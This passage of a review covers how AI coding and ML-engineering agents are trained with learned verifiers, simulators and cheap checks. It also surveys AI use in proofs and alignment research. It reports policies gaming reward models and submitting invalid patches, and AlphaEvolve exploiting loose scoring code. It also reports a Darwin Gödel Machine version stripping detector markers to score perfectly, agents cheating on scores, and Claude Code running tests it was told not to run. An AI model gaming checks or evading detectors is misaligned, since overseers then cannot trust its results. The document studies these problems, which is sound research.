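*Dockerless* tries to remove execution from training altogether. Its verifier, a 9-billion-parameter model, receives the bug report, the developers' fix (the reference patch) and the candidate patch. It first writes two to four questions about where the fix should take effect, what the repaired code should do, which tests would confirm it, or what else might break. For each question, a sub-agent searches the repository with read-only commands and returns a short answer with file names and line numbers. The verifier then reads the answers alongside both patches and predicts 1 for a correct patch or 0 for a wrong one. The score is based on the relative probabilities of 1 and 0.

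The published prompts give the sub-agents the bug report and the reference patch but not the candidate patch. One set of answers could therefore be reused for every attempt to fix the same bug, although the researchers generated new questions for each evaluation.

To produce training data for the verifier, a larger model, GLM-5, carried out the whole procedure on patches with known test results. The verifier, a small model, then learned to imitate only the investigations whose verdicts agreed with the tests. Those investigations covered 3,700 bugs.

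The Dockerless verifier's AUC was 81.0% on 500 attempts at SWE-bench Verified bugs, half of them correct. The best earlier open verifier, a reader from DeepSWE, scored 66.7%. The comparison probably favors Dockerless, because *SWE-RM* lists the DeepSWE reader's input as the log and the patch, with no reference patch. GPT-5.4, which was given the reference patch, scored 75.9% without special training.

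Exploring the repository accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Dockerless scored 78.3% with no questions. Four questions gave the best result, and six or eight did slightly worse. But exploration can help when a correct patch looks unlike the reference. One patch for the plotting library Matplotlib passed its tests but had a different structure from the developers' fix. It scored 0.468 on text similarity and 0.035 with the DeepSWE reader. Dockerless found that the patch covered both axes and kept the intended color rules, and scored it 0.996.

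### Training with Dockerless

The researchers used Dockerless twice to train Qwen3.5-9B. They first collected 16,000 attempts on a basic Linux system without the projects' dependencies, and fine-tuned the model on the 4,000 that Dockerless scored highest. They then applied GRPO, with the average of two Dockerless evaluations as the reward. The table shows the percentage of bugs solved on three benchmarks. All the reinforcement-learning runs start from the model fine-tuned on the attempts Dockerless selected.

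| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| Fine-tuning on all 16,000 attempts | 58.8 | 41.3 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning on a random 4,000 | 58.2 | 44.3 | 32.0 |
| Fine-tuning on 4,000 from working environments | 60.0 | 48.3 | 33.9 |
| Fine-tuning on Dockerless's best 4,000 | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| Then reinforcement learning with the DeepSWE reader | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |
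| Then reinforcement learning with Dockerless | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| Then reinforcement learning with real tests | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

Filtering produced most of the improvement on the second and third benchmarks. Training on every attempt didn't help, while training on Dockerless's selection worked about as well as training on attempts from working environments.

In the reinforcement-learning stage, the agent trained with Dockerless rewards scored within 1.3 points of the agent trained with real tests on every benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the gap of 0.4 points is two bugs out of 500. But this stage added little with either reward, an average of 1.9 points with real tests and 1.2 with Dockerless, so there was little room for a difference to appear. The agent trained with real tests could also execute code while it worked, so the reward was not the only difference between the two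 runs.

Training lasted only 50 steps, which is short for testing whether a policy will learn to game the verifier. The fine-tuned maths verifier in Huang and colleagues' experiment worked for about 450 updates before the policy learned to fool it. With longer training, a policy might learn to fool Dockerless too.

Although Dockerless judges attempts by reading, it took longer to evaluate each one than either the DeepSWE reader or real tests. Evaluation was still only 7.2% of the total time. Dockerless reduces setup work, which matters most for old or private code that no longer builds or has few tests.

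### Whether training can do without execution

Dockerless still depends on tests that someone ran earlier. Its 3,700 training bugs all needed working environments, as did the 100,000 rollouts behind SWE-RM. A developer sets up these environments once and can then apply the verifier to repositories that have none, provided it remains accurate there. On a second set of attempts, from a benchmark covering several programming languages, Dockerless's AUC was 72.1%, about nine points lower than on SWE-bench Verified.

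Every Dockerless evaluation also needs a reference patch. Bugs that have already been fixed have one in the project's history, so the method can use them as training tasks. It can't judge a fix for a bug that nobody has solved yet, though SWE-RM and the reader in *R2E-Gym* can attempt to.

Some errors are hard to find by reading code. Ugare and Chandra found that, in the patches the model still misjudged with their stricter prompt, it sometimes assumed what a function did without tracing its code. When a third-party library's source code was unavailable, the model inferred a function's behavior from its name. Dockerless works without the projects' dependencies installed, so it probably has the same weakness. Ugare and Chandra suggest their method as a training reward but did not train a policy with it.

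Another approach is to have a model imitate the environment. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song et al., 2026) used ordinary software to read and edit files, and a trained model to predict the output of any command that would run the project's code. A second model predicts the final test report and then the verdict. Both models learned from real runs in containers and see the reference patch. The smaller version of the second model agreed with real tests on 75% of attempts, and its precision and recall imply a J of about 0.5.

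Training on simulated feedback raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.2% to 52.0% with fine-tuning, and to 55.0% with reinforcement learning. When Sun and colleagues used a reward model that gave its verdict without reasoning first, the model being trained began submitting short, invalid patches after about 20 steps. In a test on 4,000 training examples, reasoning raised the reward model's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%. But Huang and colleagues found that a verifier that reasoned was easier to game on maths problems, so written reasoning alone is not a dependable defense against gaming.

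Replacing the final check is easier than replacing the feedback an agent gets while it works. With real command output, the agent MiniMax-M2.1 solved 68.4% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. With simulated output, it solved 60.2% at best, and 55.2% with the smaller simulator. *Dockerless* tested agents with no project environment. Four leading models lost between 3.0 and 13.9 points on three benchmarks, 7.1 on average. The model trained with Dockerless rewards fell from 62.0% to 53.8% on SWE-bench Verified, so its 62.0% score depends on being able to run code during the evaluation.

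Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, found a much smaller loss. When they told Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to fix 200 bugs without running tests, the solve rate fell by only 1.25 percentage points on average. Claude Code used less than half as many tokens and took about half the time, while Codex saved little. But Claude Code sometimes ran tests anyway. When the researchers blocked the test commands, it solved 63 of 100 bugs, compared with 67 when it could run them freely.

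That four-point loss is close to the three or four points that GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the Dockerless test, lost without an environment. With only 100 bugs per benchmark, Lin and colleagues could rule out a difference of more than five points in just one of their six comparisons. Their data also suggest that strong agents lose so little because running more of the same checks would have exposed few of their remaining errors. Between 81% and 100% of the commercial agents' failed patches had already passed the agents' own checks.

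The loss may be larger in compiled languages. Dockerless compared its two fine-tuned models by language, and the one trained on attempts from working environments did 7.0 points better on Rust and 13.3 points better on C. The paper suggests that compiler messages may explain this. The other model did better on TypeScript and C++ by similar margins, but those results are based on only 30 and 12 bugs.

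Recent projects have kept real tests as the reward. *FC-SWE* (2026) trains agents to recover from failed attempts and passes the error output to the next attempt. It uses the official test procedure so that a change of verifier doesn't confound its comparison. *CodeMidas* (2026) generates its own tests and rewards the agent for passing them, without a learned verifier. It uses reviews of the agents' solutions to find and remove training tasks whose tests give the wrong verdict.

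## Training experiments where each check takes minutes or hours

Checking an AI's work takes longer in machine-learning engineering than in software repair, where the tests that judge a patch often finish in seconds. The AI writes a program that prepares data, trains a model and makes predictions, so checking the program requires training the model. Most experiments use past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. A grader compares the program's predictions with hidden answers and works out where the score would have ranked on the human leaderboard.

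### What one task costs

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, give a formula for the execution time that each training task requires:

rollouts per task × steps per rollout × time per execution

The Meta researchers used 4 rollouts per task, each of up to 20 steps. An average execution on the original competitions took 196 seconds, so one task could need 4.4 hours. A training run of 100 updates with 16 tasks each could need about 7,000 hours. Running the rollouts in parallel shortens the wait but not the total execution time, because each execution needs its own machine, while model calls can share one.

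With fewer rollouts, GRPO would have fewer results to compare, and with fewer steps, the agent would have less chance to fix its mistakes. Researchers have therefore focused on the time per execution by shrinking the experiments, replacing most of them with predictions, and making time part of what the policy learns to optimize.

### Shrinking the experiment

Zhou and colleagues found that most of the execution time comes from the size of the datasets, which averaged about 4.09 million samples in the competitions they started from. Cutting a real dataset down to a few hundred samples would change the test set, so results could no longer be compared with the human leaderboard. Their system, SandMLE, instead uses language models to create complete new tasks with 50 to 200 samples each.

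For one task, SandMLE changed the subject of a competition from identifying animal species in photographs to identifying road damage seen from a moving vehicle, but kept its 23 classes of very uneven size. A program drew 147 artificial images, blurred them, and labeled them with a hidden rule based on edges, contrast and texture. It also ran several baseline solutions to set the scores needed for bronze, silver and gold medals. The system generated tasks from 60 competitions, and 912 remained after automatic checks removed those with broken code or medal thresholds in the wrong order.

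The average execution time fell from 196 to 14 seconds, cutting the time per task from 4.4 hours to about 19 minutes. The reward gave partial credit: up to 0.1 for the right format, 0.3 for a valid submission, and another 0.6 in stages for beating the median and reaching each medal. The largest model won half as many medals when the reward covered only format and gold medals.

The table shows the share of 22 real competitions in which each model won a medal. The middle column is for models that imitated Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions to the 60 original competitions.

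| Model | Untrained | Imitation | SandMLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.6% | 13.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.2% | 18.2% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 13.6% | 22.7% | 27.3% |

Each competition is worth 4.5 points, so models trained with SandMLE won medals in one to three more competitions than the untrained models. The gains also depended on the scaffold, the software that manages an agent's prompts and tools. On 62 competitions from the MLE-Dojo collection, training raised the 30-billion-parameter model's leaderboard score from 29.1 to 38.6 with one scaffold, but only from 26.0 to 28.7 with another.

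Zhou and colleagues did not train the same models on the full-size competitions, so their experiment can't show how much the agents missed by training on small datasets. With 147 images, an agent probably can't learn how to handle files that don't fit in memory, which methods work well only with a lot of data, or when to try an idea on a small sample before spending hours on it. Training also limited each execution to 90 seconds, while the trained agents had up to four hours per execution on the real competitions. The researchers excluded rollouts that exceeded the 90-second limit from the update, so the policy never learned to plan its use of time.

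Small test sets also make the reward partly a matter of luck. If the grader holds back 40 of the 147 images, the measured accuracy of a solution that is right 70% of the time has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which could be enough to win or lose a medal. More attempts at the same task would not average this out, because the 40 images stay the same. The agent can also request a grade and revise its work during a rollout, so it can keep whichever version happens to score best on those images.

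### Predicting the result

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), at the University of Illinois and Amazon, keep the real competitions but skip most of the code runs. Their method, World Model RL (WMRL), uses a world model, which predicts how an environment will respond to an action. Here the world model is an ordinary language model that reads the task description and the agent's code, then predicts what running the code would produce. They used the same Qwen3.5 model as both agent and world model, so the agent could not be learning from a stronger model, and they trained only the agent.

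They split the predictor's error into two parts:

predicted score = real score + bias + noise

Averaging many of the predictor's scores for the same attempt would remove the noise but not the bias. Suppose a decision-tree script would really score 0.60 and a neural-network script would score 0.50, but the predictor overrates neural networks by 0.20. Its average predictions are then 0.60 and 0.70, so more comparisons push the policy further towards the worse script. Noise of the same size would mostly slow learning, as random verifier errors do.

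WMRL's theory expresses this as a limit on the policy's shortfall, which is how far its expected score is below the best possible one. After T training steps with predicted scores alone, the expected shortfall is at most:

(1 − γμ/4)^T × initial shortfall + 32M²B²/μ + 4LγV/μ

Here γ is the size of each training step, B is the largest bias, and V is the variance of one group's update, including the effect of the noise. L, M and μ are constants of the policy and the task. More training shrinks the first term towards zero, and smaller steps shrink the last. The middle term contains neither T nor γ, so the guarantee can never fall below it.

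This is an upper limit on the shortfall. Some biased predictors cause a smaller one, and a predictor that overrates every attempt in a group by the same amount causes none.

### Using a few real runs to correct the rest

WMRL runs the code for about 10% of the groups and uses the real scores to fit a curve that corrects the predicted ones. For instance, if attempts with a predicted score of 0.8 actually average 0.5, a later prediction of 0.8 counts as 0.5. The curve can never slope downwards. WMRL starts using it after collecting 200 pairs of predicted and real scores. It refits the curve after every 64 more pairs because the predictor's errors change as the policy changes.

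To reduce the effect of noise, WMRL gives the really executed groups more weight in each update:

weight = 1 + current error ÷ error at the end of the warm-up

The error is the average squared gap between corrected predictions and real scores. Predicted groups always have a weight of 1, and the researchers cap the weight of real groups at 4.

With both corrections, the bias term in the guarantee shrinks towards zero as training continues. But the proof assumes that the average prediction depends only on the real score and rises with it. The neural-network example breaks this assumption, since two scripts with the same real score would get different predictions. The curve can't fix that error because it never reverses the order of two predictions. It can only flatten where higher predictions no longer mean higher scores, which reduces the effect of misleading differences.

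Yang and colleagues trained on 45 competitions and tested on 14 others from MLE-Dojo and 60 tasks from DSBench, a data-science benchmark. The scores are percentiles on the human leaderboards.

| Reward used in training | 4B: MLE-Dojo | 4B: DSBench | 9B: MLE-Dojo | 9B: DSBench | GPU-hours (9B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.3 | 17.1 | 9.6 | 23.9 | – |
| Real execution | 15.2 | 25.7 | 18.8 | 31.2 | 1,174 |
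| Prediction alone | 12.9 | 23.1 | 16.1 | 28.0 | 330 |
| Mixture, no correction | 13.5 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 29.5 | – |
| Mixture, noise correction only | 14.9 | 26.2 | 18.0 | 31.2 | – |
| Mixture, bias correction only | 15.7 | 28.1 | 19.4 | 31.7 | – |
| Mixture, both corrections (WMRL) | 16.4 | 28.8 | 21.6 | 32.8 | 349 |

For the 9-billion-parameter agent on MLE-Dojo, prediction alone achieved about 70% of the improvement from real execution with 28% of the computation. Mixing in real runs without corrections added less than a point. Correcting for bias and noise added another 4.8 points, and the bias correction helped more than the noise correction in all four columns.

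The full method also beat training with real execution throughout, whereas the theory predicts only that it can match it. One possible reason is that real execution scores every failed submission zero, while predicted scores can separate a near miss from a hopeless attempt. The difference could also be partly luck, because the MLE-Dojo test has only 14 competitions, and averaging each score over eight attempts by the trained agent doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. The saving in computation is much larger and less likely to be due to chance.

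The time saving may not be the same in bigger experiments. The researchers chose the smallest competitions in each category for training and stopped every execution after 20 minutes. There would be more time to save in experiments that take hours, but their results may be harder to predict.

The same team tried the corrections on a simulated robot arm. A vision model called Robometer estimated the robot's progress from eight frames of each rollout, and the simulator reported whether the task had succeeded. Reinforcement learning raised the policy's success rate from 37.4% to 38.3% with the success signal alone, 39.2% with the estimates alone, and 41.2% with both plus the corrections. But Robometer needs frames from a rollout that has already run, so this use of the method improved the reward but did not reduce the number of trials.

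### How training comes to favor fast solutions

Some training systems don't wait for slow rollouts. Separate workers run the attempts and send back each result when it is ready, and the policy learns from whatever has arrived. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, show that this favors fast solutions even when they score worse. Over a period of length T, the number of results from one type of solution is roughly:

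probability of choosing it × T ÷ time to run it

Suppose a policy is equally likely to choose a simple method that takes 1 second and has an advantage of 0.1, or a better one that takes 100 seconds and has an advantage of 0.5. In the time the slow method produces one result, the fast one produces a hundred, so the fast method contributes 100 × 0.1 = 10 to the updates and the slow one only 0.5. Slow attempts are also more likely to hit the time limit and receive no reward.

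This happened on a Kaggle task to predict which online requests for free pizza succeed. As training went on, the agent wrote faster and faster programs until it settled on logistic regression, a simple statistical method that ran in less than a second and scored 0.64.

Duration-aware training corrects for how often results arrive by multiplying each update by the time the attempt took. In the example, the contributions become 10 × 1 = 10 for the fast method and 0.5 × 100 = 50 for the slow one, which restores the one-to-five ratio of their advantages. With this change, the agent found slower but better solutions to the pizza task, such as gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees. Its programs still tended to get faster over time. The weighting also can't recover anything from an attempt that never finishes.

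The full system also gave partial credit to programs that failed partway through. A frozen copy of the model inserted print statements into each program, and the reward rose slightly for each stage the program reached, such as loading the data. A separate copy did this because the model being trained could otherwise have learned to print the messages without doing the work. After training, a 3-billion-parameter model scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on most of 12 competitions. But the researchers trained a new model for each competition, which took one to three days on eight GPUs, or roughly 190 to 580 GPU-hours.

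### Rewarding speed on purpose

Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, take nearly the opposite approach. Their method, published in September 2026, charges each attempt for the time it uses:

relative reward = score − ρ × execution time

The rate ρ is the score per second that the agent could earn with its best solutions. Nobody knows this rate in advance, so the method estimates it from stored attempts and updates the estimate during training. Tian and Yang prove for a simplified setting that repeating this process leads to the highest possible rate if the estimates are accurate.

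The formula is easy to exploit. A program that crashes on its first line scores zero but takes almost no time, so it could beat a working program whose time penalty exceeds its score. The researchers therefore give every failed program a score of −10 and the time penalty for running to the full limit.

With a limited time budget, the method's average score on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 Kaggle competitions, was 19.2% better than ordinary reinforcement learning's, excluding the tasks with the largest and smallest gains. On NanoGPT, a challenge to train a small language model to a target error of 3.28 as quickly as possible, the method's final error was below the target by an 85.7% larger margin. This doesn't mean that training was 85.7% faster.

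These tests measure what an agent achieves in a given time, which is what the method trains it to do. The method may be less suitable for someone who wants a single good model. If logistic regression scores 0.64 in one second and gradient boosting scores 0.70 in 100 seconds, their rates are 0.64 and 0.007 per second. At a ρ of 0.64, their relative rewards are 0 and about −63. The reward-rate objective would therefore favor logistic regression, the kind of fast but weaker solution that duration-aware training is meant to avoid. The reward-rate objective makes sense when machine time is scarce and there are many problems to solve. It also shortens later checks, because the policy learns to write faster programs. Duration-aware training is the better choice for a developer who can wait two minutes for a better model.

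### The price of a simulated environment

A language model can also simulate the response to each of an agent's actions, as SWE-World did for code, but doing this well is expensive. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Trace2Env, a simulator for environments that are no longer available but have left records of past use. Trace2Env turns these records into a reference book of commands, rules and examples. A model then uses the book to predict the response to each action, while keeping track of what has changed.

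The table gives the cost and waiting time for one simulated response, with two different models running the simulator.

| Environment | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line terminal | $0.21, 41 s | $0.03, 48 s |
| Software-engineering tools | $0.20, 25 s | $0.43, 25 s |
| Android phone | $0.31, 46 s | $0.59, 49 s |
| Web browser | $0.39, 18 s | $0.68, 45 s |

At GPT-5.6 Sol's terminal rate, simulating a 20-step rollout would cost about $4 and take almost 14 minutes. Twenty real executions of SandMLE's small experiments take less than five minutes. Simulation at these prices makes sense if the real environment is unavailable or dangerous, or if each action takes several minutes. It is a poor substitute for an ordinary terminal, which usually responds immediately.

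A cheaper simulator can give very misleading results. Long and colleagues tested an agent that succeeded 93% of the time in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. When a model with a plain prompt simulated the game, the agent appeared to succeed 97% of the time, but only 3% of those attempts succeeded when the researchers replayed the same actions in the real game. In one case, the agent used a "put" command that the game does not support. The simulator reported that the object was in place, and its later responses were consistent with that mistake.

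With Trace2Env, the agent succeeded in 88% of simulated games and 85% of replays. The gap was wider in SciWorld, a game about science experiments, where the rates were 87.5% and 60%. Long and colleagues did not train an agent in either simulator. An agent trained in the plainly prompted simulator would have received nearly all its rewards for attempts that fail in the real game.

### Trials that cause wear or cannot be undone

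The cost formula includes only time, but a physical trial can also use up materials or damage equipment. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of substitutes for real environments, lists wear on robots, collisions with objects or people, and the small number of robots available to run trials in parallel. Some digital actions are irreversible too, and restarting the software does not undo their effects on someone's real account.

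Sherry Yang discusses slow checks in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026). Training a machine-learning model can take days, and confirming a scientific result can take months. If the policy is updated on other attempts in the meantime, the result comes from an outdated version of it. Training methods correct for this with the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an action, but the ratio can grow exponentially. If each update raises the probability by 2%, it is about seven times as high after 100 updates. GRPO usually ignores further increases once the ratio is well above 1, so a success that took weeks to confirm might have no effect on the policy.

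Yang recommends that agents practice mostly in a learned world model and act in the real world only occasionally. Each real result should improve both the agent and the world model. Hand-written simulators are an older alternative, but policies trained in them often fail on real equipment because the simulated images or physics differ from the real ones. In laboratory science, a simulation may leave out effects that determine an experiment's outcome.

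These are arguments for a research program, and physical trials would be needed to show how well it works. WMRL corrects its predictor by running a share of attempts for real, which is harder when actions are irreversible. A failed Kaggle program wastes at most 20 minutes, but a policy trained on overoptimistic predictions could break a robot arm in its first real trial. A developer would have to screen those trials for safety first, and blocked attempts would never help correct the predictor.

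### Where prediction should fail

Some results can't be predicted from the code alone. Two training scripts may differ only in one setting, and the better choice may depend on patterns in data the predictor doesn't have. Random starting values can also change the outcome. WMRL's designers expect their method to handle such tasks by relying more on real execution, because the predictor's error stays high and this gives the real groups more weight. But that weight is capped at 4, so if one group in eight is real, it supplies at most 4/11, or 36%, of the total weight. The fitted curve offers some further protection, because it flattens when predictions are unrelated to real scores, and the predicted groups then have little effect on the policy.

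Unfamiliar attempts are probably a harder problem, since the correction comes from attempts the policy has already made. Trace2Env's results on Android show how much familiarity can matter. With GPT-5.6 Sol, its reference book improved predictions by 7.3 points out of 100 for apps that appeared in the records used to build it, but gave no improvement for other apps. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the gains were 15.0 points for apps in the records and 4.4 points for other apps.

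A self-improving system is supposed to find unfamiliar attempts, but a small random sample of real runs will contain few of them. If 1% of attempts use a new idea and WMRL executes one group of eight attempts per training step, it will execute an attempt that uses the idea about once every 12 steps. In the meantime, a predictor that scores the idea too low could train the policy to abandon it. Choosing some of the real runs because they look unusual would test new ideas sooner, but the correction curve would then need to account for examples that are no longer typical of the policy's attempts.

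## Evidence from AI systems used in research and engineering

Training experiments can isolate the effect of a verifier, but most use small models and short runs. Large AI systems used in research and engineering provide a different kind of evidence. If accurate checks that take few resources to run drive self-improvement, AI should have advanced furthest in the fields that have them. It broadly has, but those fields also differ from others in ways unrelated to their checks.

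### Mathematical proofs

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a post on the Lean community blog.

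The certification had four parts. The formal statement came from Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several independently written checkers accepted an exported copy of the proof, which malicious code in the original files could not affect. Human judgement was needed mainly for the statement, which is two lines long, plus the definitions it relies on.

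Checking the proof took little computation for such an important result. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the checker con-leche accepted the exported proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, or about 3.5 thread-hours. Another checker, nanoda, took 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads, or about 37 thread-hours. Neither figure includes compiling the proof's 175,187 modules. An older version of con-leche neither accepted nor rejected the proof because it did not support a feature the proof used.

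Other exact checks take far more processor time. Another project used Lean to confirm the Riemann hypothesis, which says where the zeros of the zeta function lie, but only for zeros up to a height of 100 million. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quotes the project's report that the build took over 240,000 processor hours. Most of that time went to compilation or calculation that Sutherland's timings leave out, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, a formal proof that works through a huge number of cases can take a lot of computation to check.

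Lean's checkers also needed repairs in 2026. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers as AI models became good at finding them. In response, Breitner wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked. The DeepSeek proofs that relied on a faulty Lean command come close to an example, although that fault was outside the kernel.

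Mathematicians now use these checks to decide what to announce. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with its results fully formulated in Lean. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the same problem with Alpöge, published three results verified in Lean and held back a fourth because its verification was unfinished.

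In both cases, Lean let people trust a result quickly. It is less clear how much Lean's feedback helped the models find the proofs, which is what matters for self-improvement.

### Programs with a numerical score

Software can score attempted solutions to many engineering problems, even when there is no proof to check. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described in 2025, used language models to propose changes to a program. Evaluation code scored each new version, and the best versions became the starting points for further changes.

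AlphaEvolve ran each program on small, easy tests first, and only programs that did well went on to larger ones, much like the two-stage check in the worked example. Novikov and colleagues considered it feasible to use around 100 compute-hours to score a single program, because the system needed thousands of proposals where its predecessor had needed millions. A check that takes a lot of compute can therefore be practical if the generator is good enough to need few attempts.

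AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. It also found a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and faster code that cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve itself used Gemini models, the faster training was a small case of an AI system speeding up its own development.

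Later in 2025, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and beat it on several. It also exploited loose scoring code. If a condition had to hold everywhere but the code tested it only at certain points, the system could find "solutions" that broke the condition between those points. The mathematicians had to write stricter scoring code to get valid results.

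The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, applied a similar search to a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on a sample of SWE-bench tasks rose from 20% to 50%. Each new version again attempted a few tasks first, and more only if it did well on those. One run still took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or about $275 per round.

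In a separate experiment meant to stop the agent from falsely claiming to have used its tools, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector looked for. Later that year, while developing a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that a version's benchmark score, though accurate, was a poor guide to how good its descendants would be, so it was the wrong measure for choosing which version to modify next. Their system judged each version partly by its descendants' results, and it reached higher scores with fewer processor hours.

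*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compared how well people could speed up a model-training script with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. METR randomly assigned participants to one of the models and gave them eight hours of working time. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Anyone can check such work by running the script and timing it. The pilot covered only this one task, so the speed-up could be quite different on tasks that are harder to check.

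### AI research on AI

Agents can also do alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended) if a benchmark scores the results. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, nine Claude agents worked in parallel on a problem scored by "performance gap recovered". A score of 1 means a model trained with the agents' method does as well as one trained on the correct labels. After 800 combined hours, the agents reached 0.97. The project cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including the model training used to test their ideas.

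In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten alignment failures to fix, including deception and sycophancy. They chose failures that public benchmarks already measure. The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them on small open models and revised them, trying to improve several safety scores at once without making the model less capable. The agents found fixes for all ten failures.

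Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* includes tests designed to catch methods that had merely been tuned to the benchmarks. It reports that the best methods also worked on benchmarks withheld from the agents, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, and on models more than four times as large. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for human researchers. However, this compares the agents' best methods after repeated testing with an average of the ideas people proposed, so much of the agents' lead may come from how many ideas they could test.

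*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three runs at the research organization Arcadia Impact that went less smoothly. Agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated openly, and it was hard to predict when they would. In other cases the score didn't measure what the task was meant to achieve, so an agent could raise it honestly and still produce nothing useful. Each run also generated a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read the logs often got the wrong impression. The experiments may cost little to run, but a person still has to interpret the results.

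Agents do much worse when the task is to judge research without running it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would score 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree on 77%.

With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so even the best model may have been little better than chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with three newer models. Two scored near 50% and one scored below that. The difference from 60% could easily be luck, so these results don't show that models are getting worse, but they don't show improvement either.

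The answer key for such a test can only be human opinion. Anthropic explains that researchers often disagree about proposals, so the team looked for cases where people agreed. Agreement does not prove that the preferred project would have produced better results. Finding that out would take months of work on both projects. A commenter on *TASTE* also objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models used few tokens and could not search the web. Both the people and the models might do better with more time.

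These two lines of work came out of the same company in the same month, which makes them useful to compare. The agents that fixed alignment failures could try an idea, see a score and try again, while the models in *TASTE* had to decide which idea was worth trying. A successful research program needs both abilities. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that weakness in the unchecked part could lead people to believe that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent is deliberately sabotaging the work.

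### Work that people have to grade

Benchmarks with automatic scores can make models look more useful than they are. In a test published in November 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

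The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A self-improvement loop that relied on these models' judgement would therefore reward some of the faults that Epoch's graders found. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

In software, too, hand grading gives different results from automated tests. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* cites METR's finding that project maintainers would not accept many of the AI-written patches that pass the SWE-bench tests. A patch can fix the bug and still be badly organized or hard to maintain, and the tests don't check for either problem.

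Models are improving on at least some of these tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements of the tasks AI can complete, adding longer and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

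That improvement counts against a strict version of the argument, that AI advances only where checking takes little time or money. Skills learned on coding and maths may carry over to designing evaluations, or developers may have trained models on human and model judgements of similar work. Measuring the carry-over is difficult because someone has to grade every attempt. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain hard to establish.

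According to OpenAI's internal figures, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the company's agents independently completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on a training run but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models. Developers can usually run and time inference code, so a lack of cheap checks probably doesn't explain that failure rate. The work may be harder, or its requirements may be difficult to write tests for.

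### The pace of progress at AI companies

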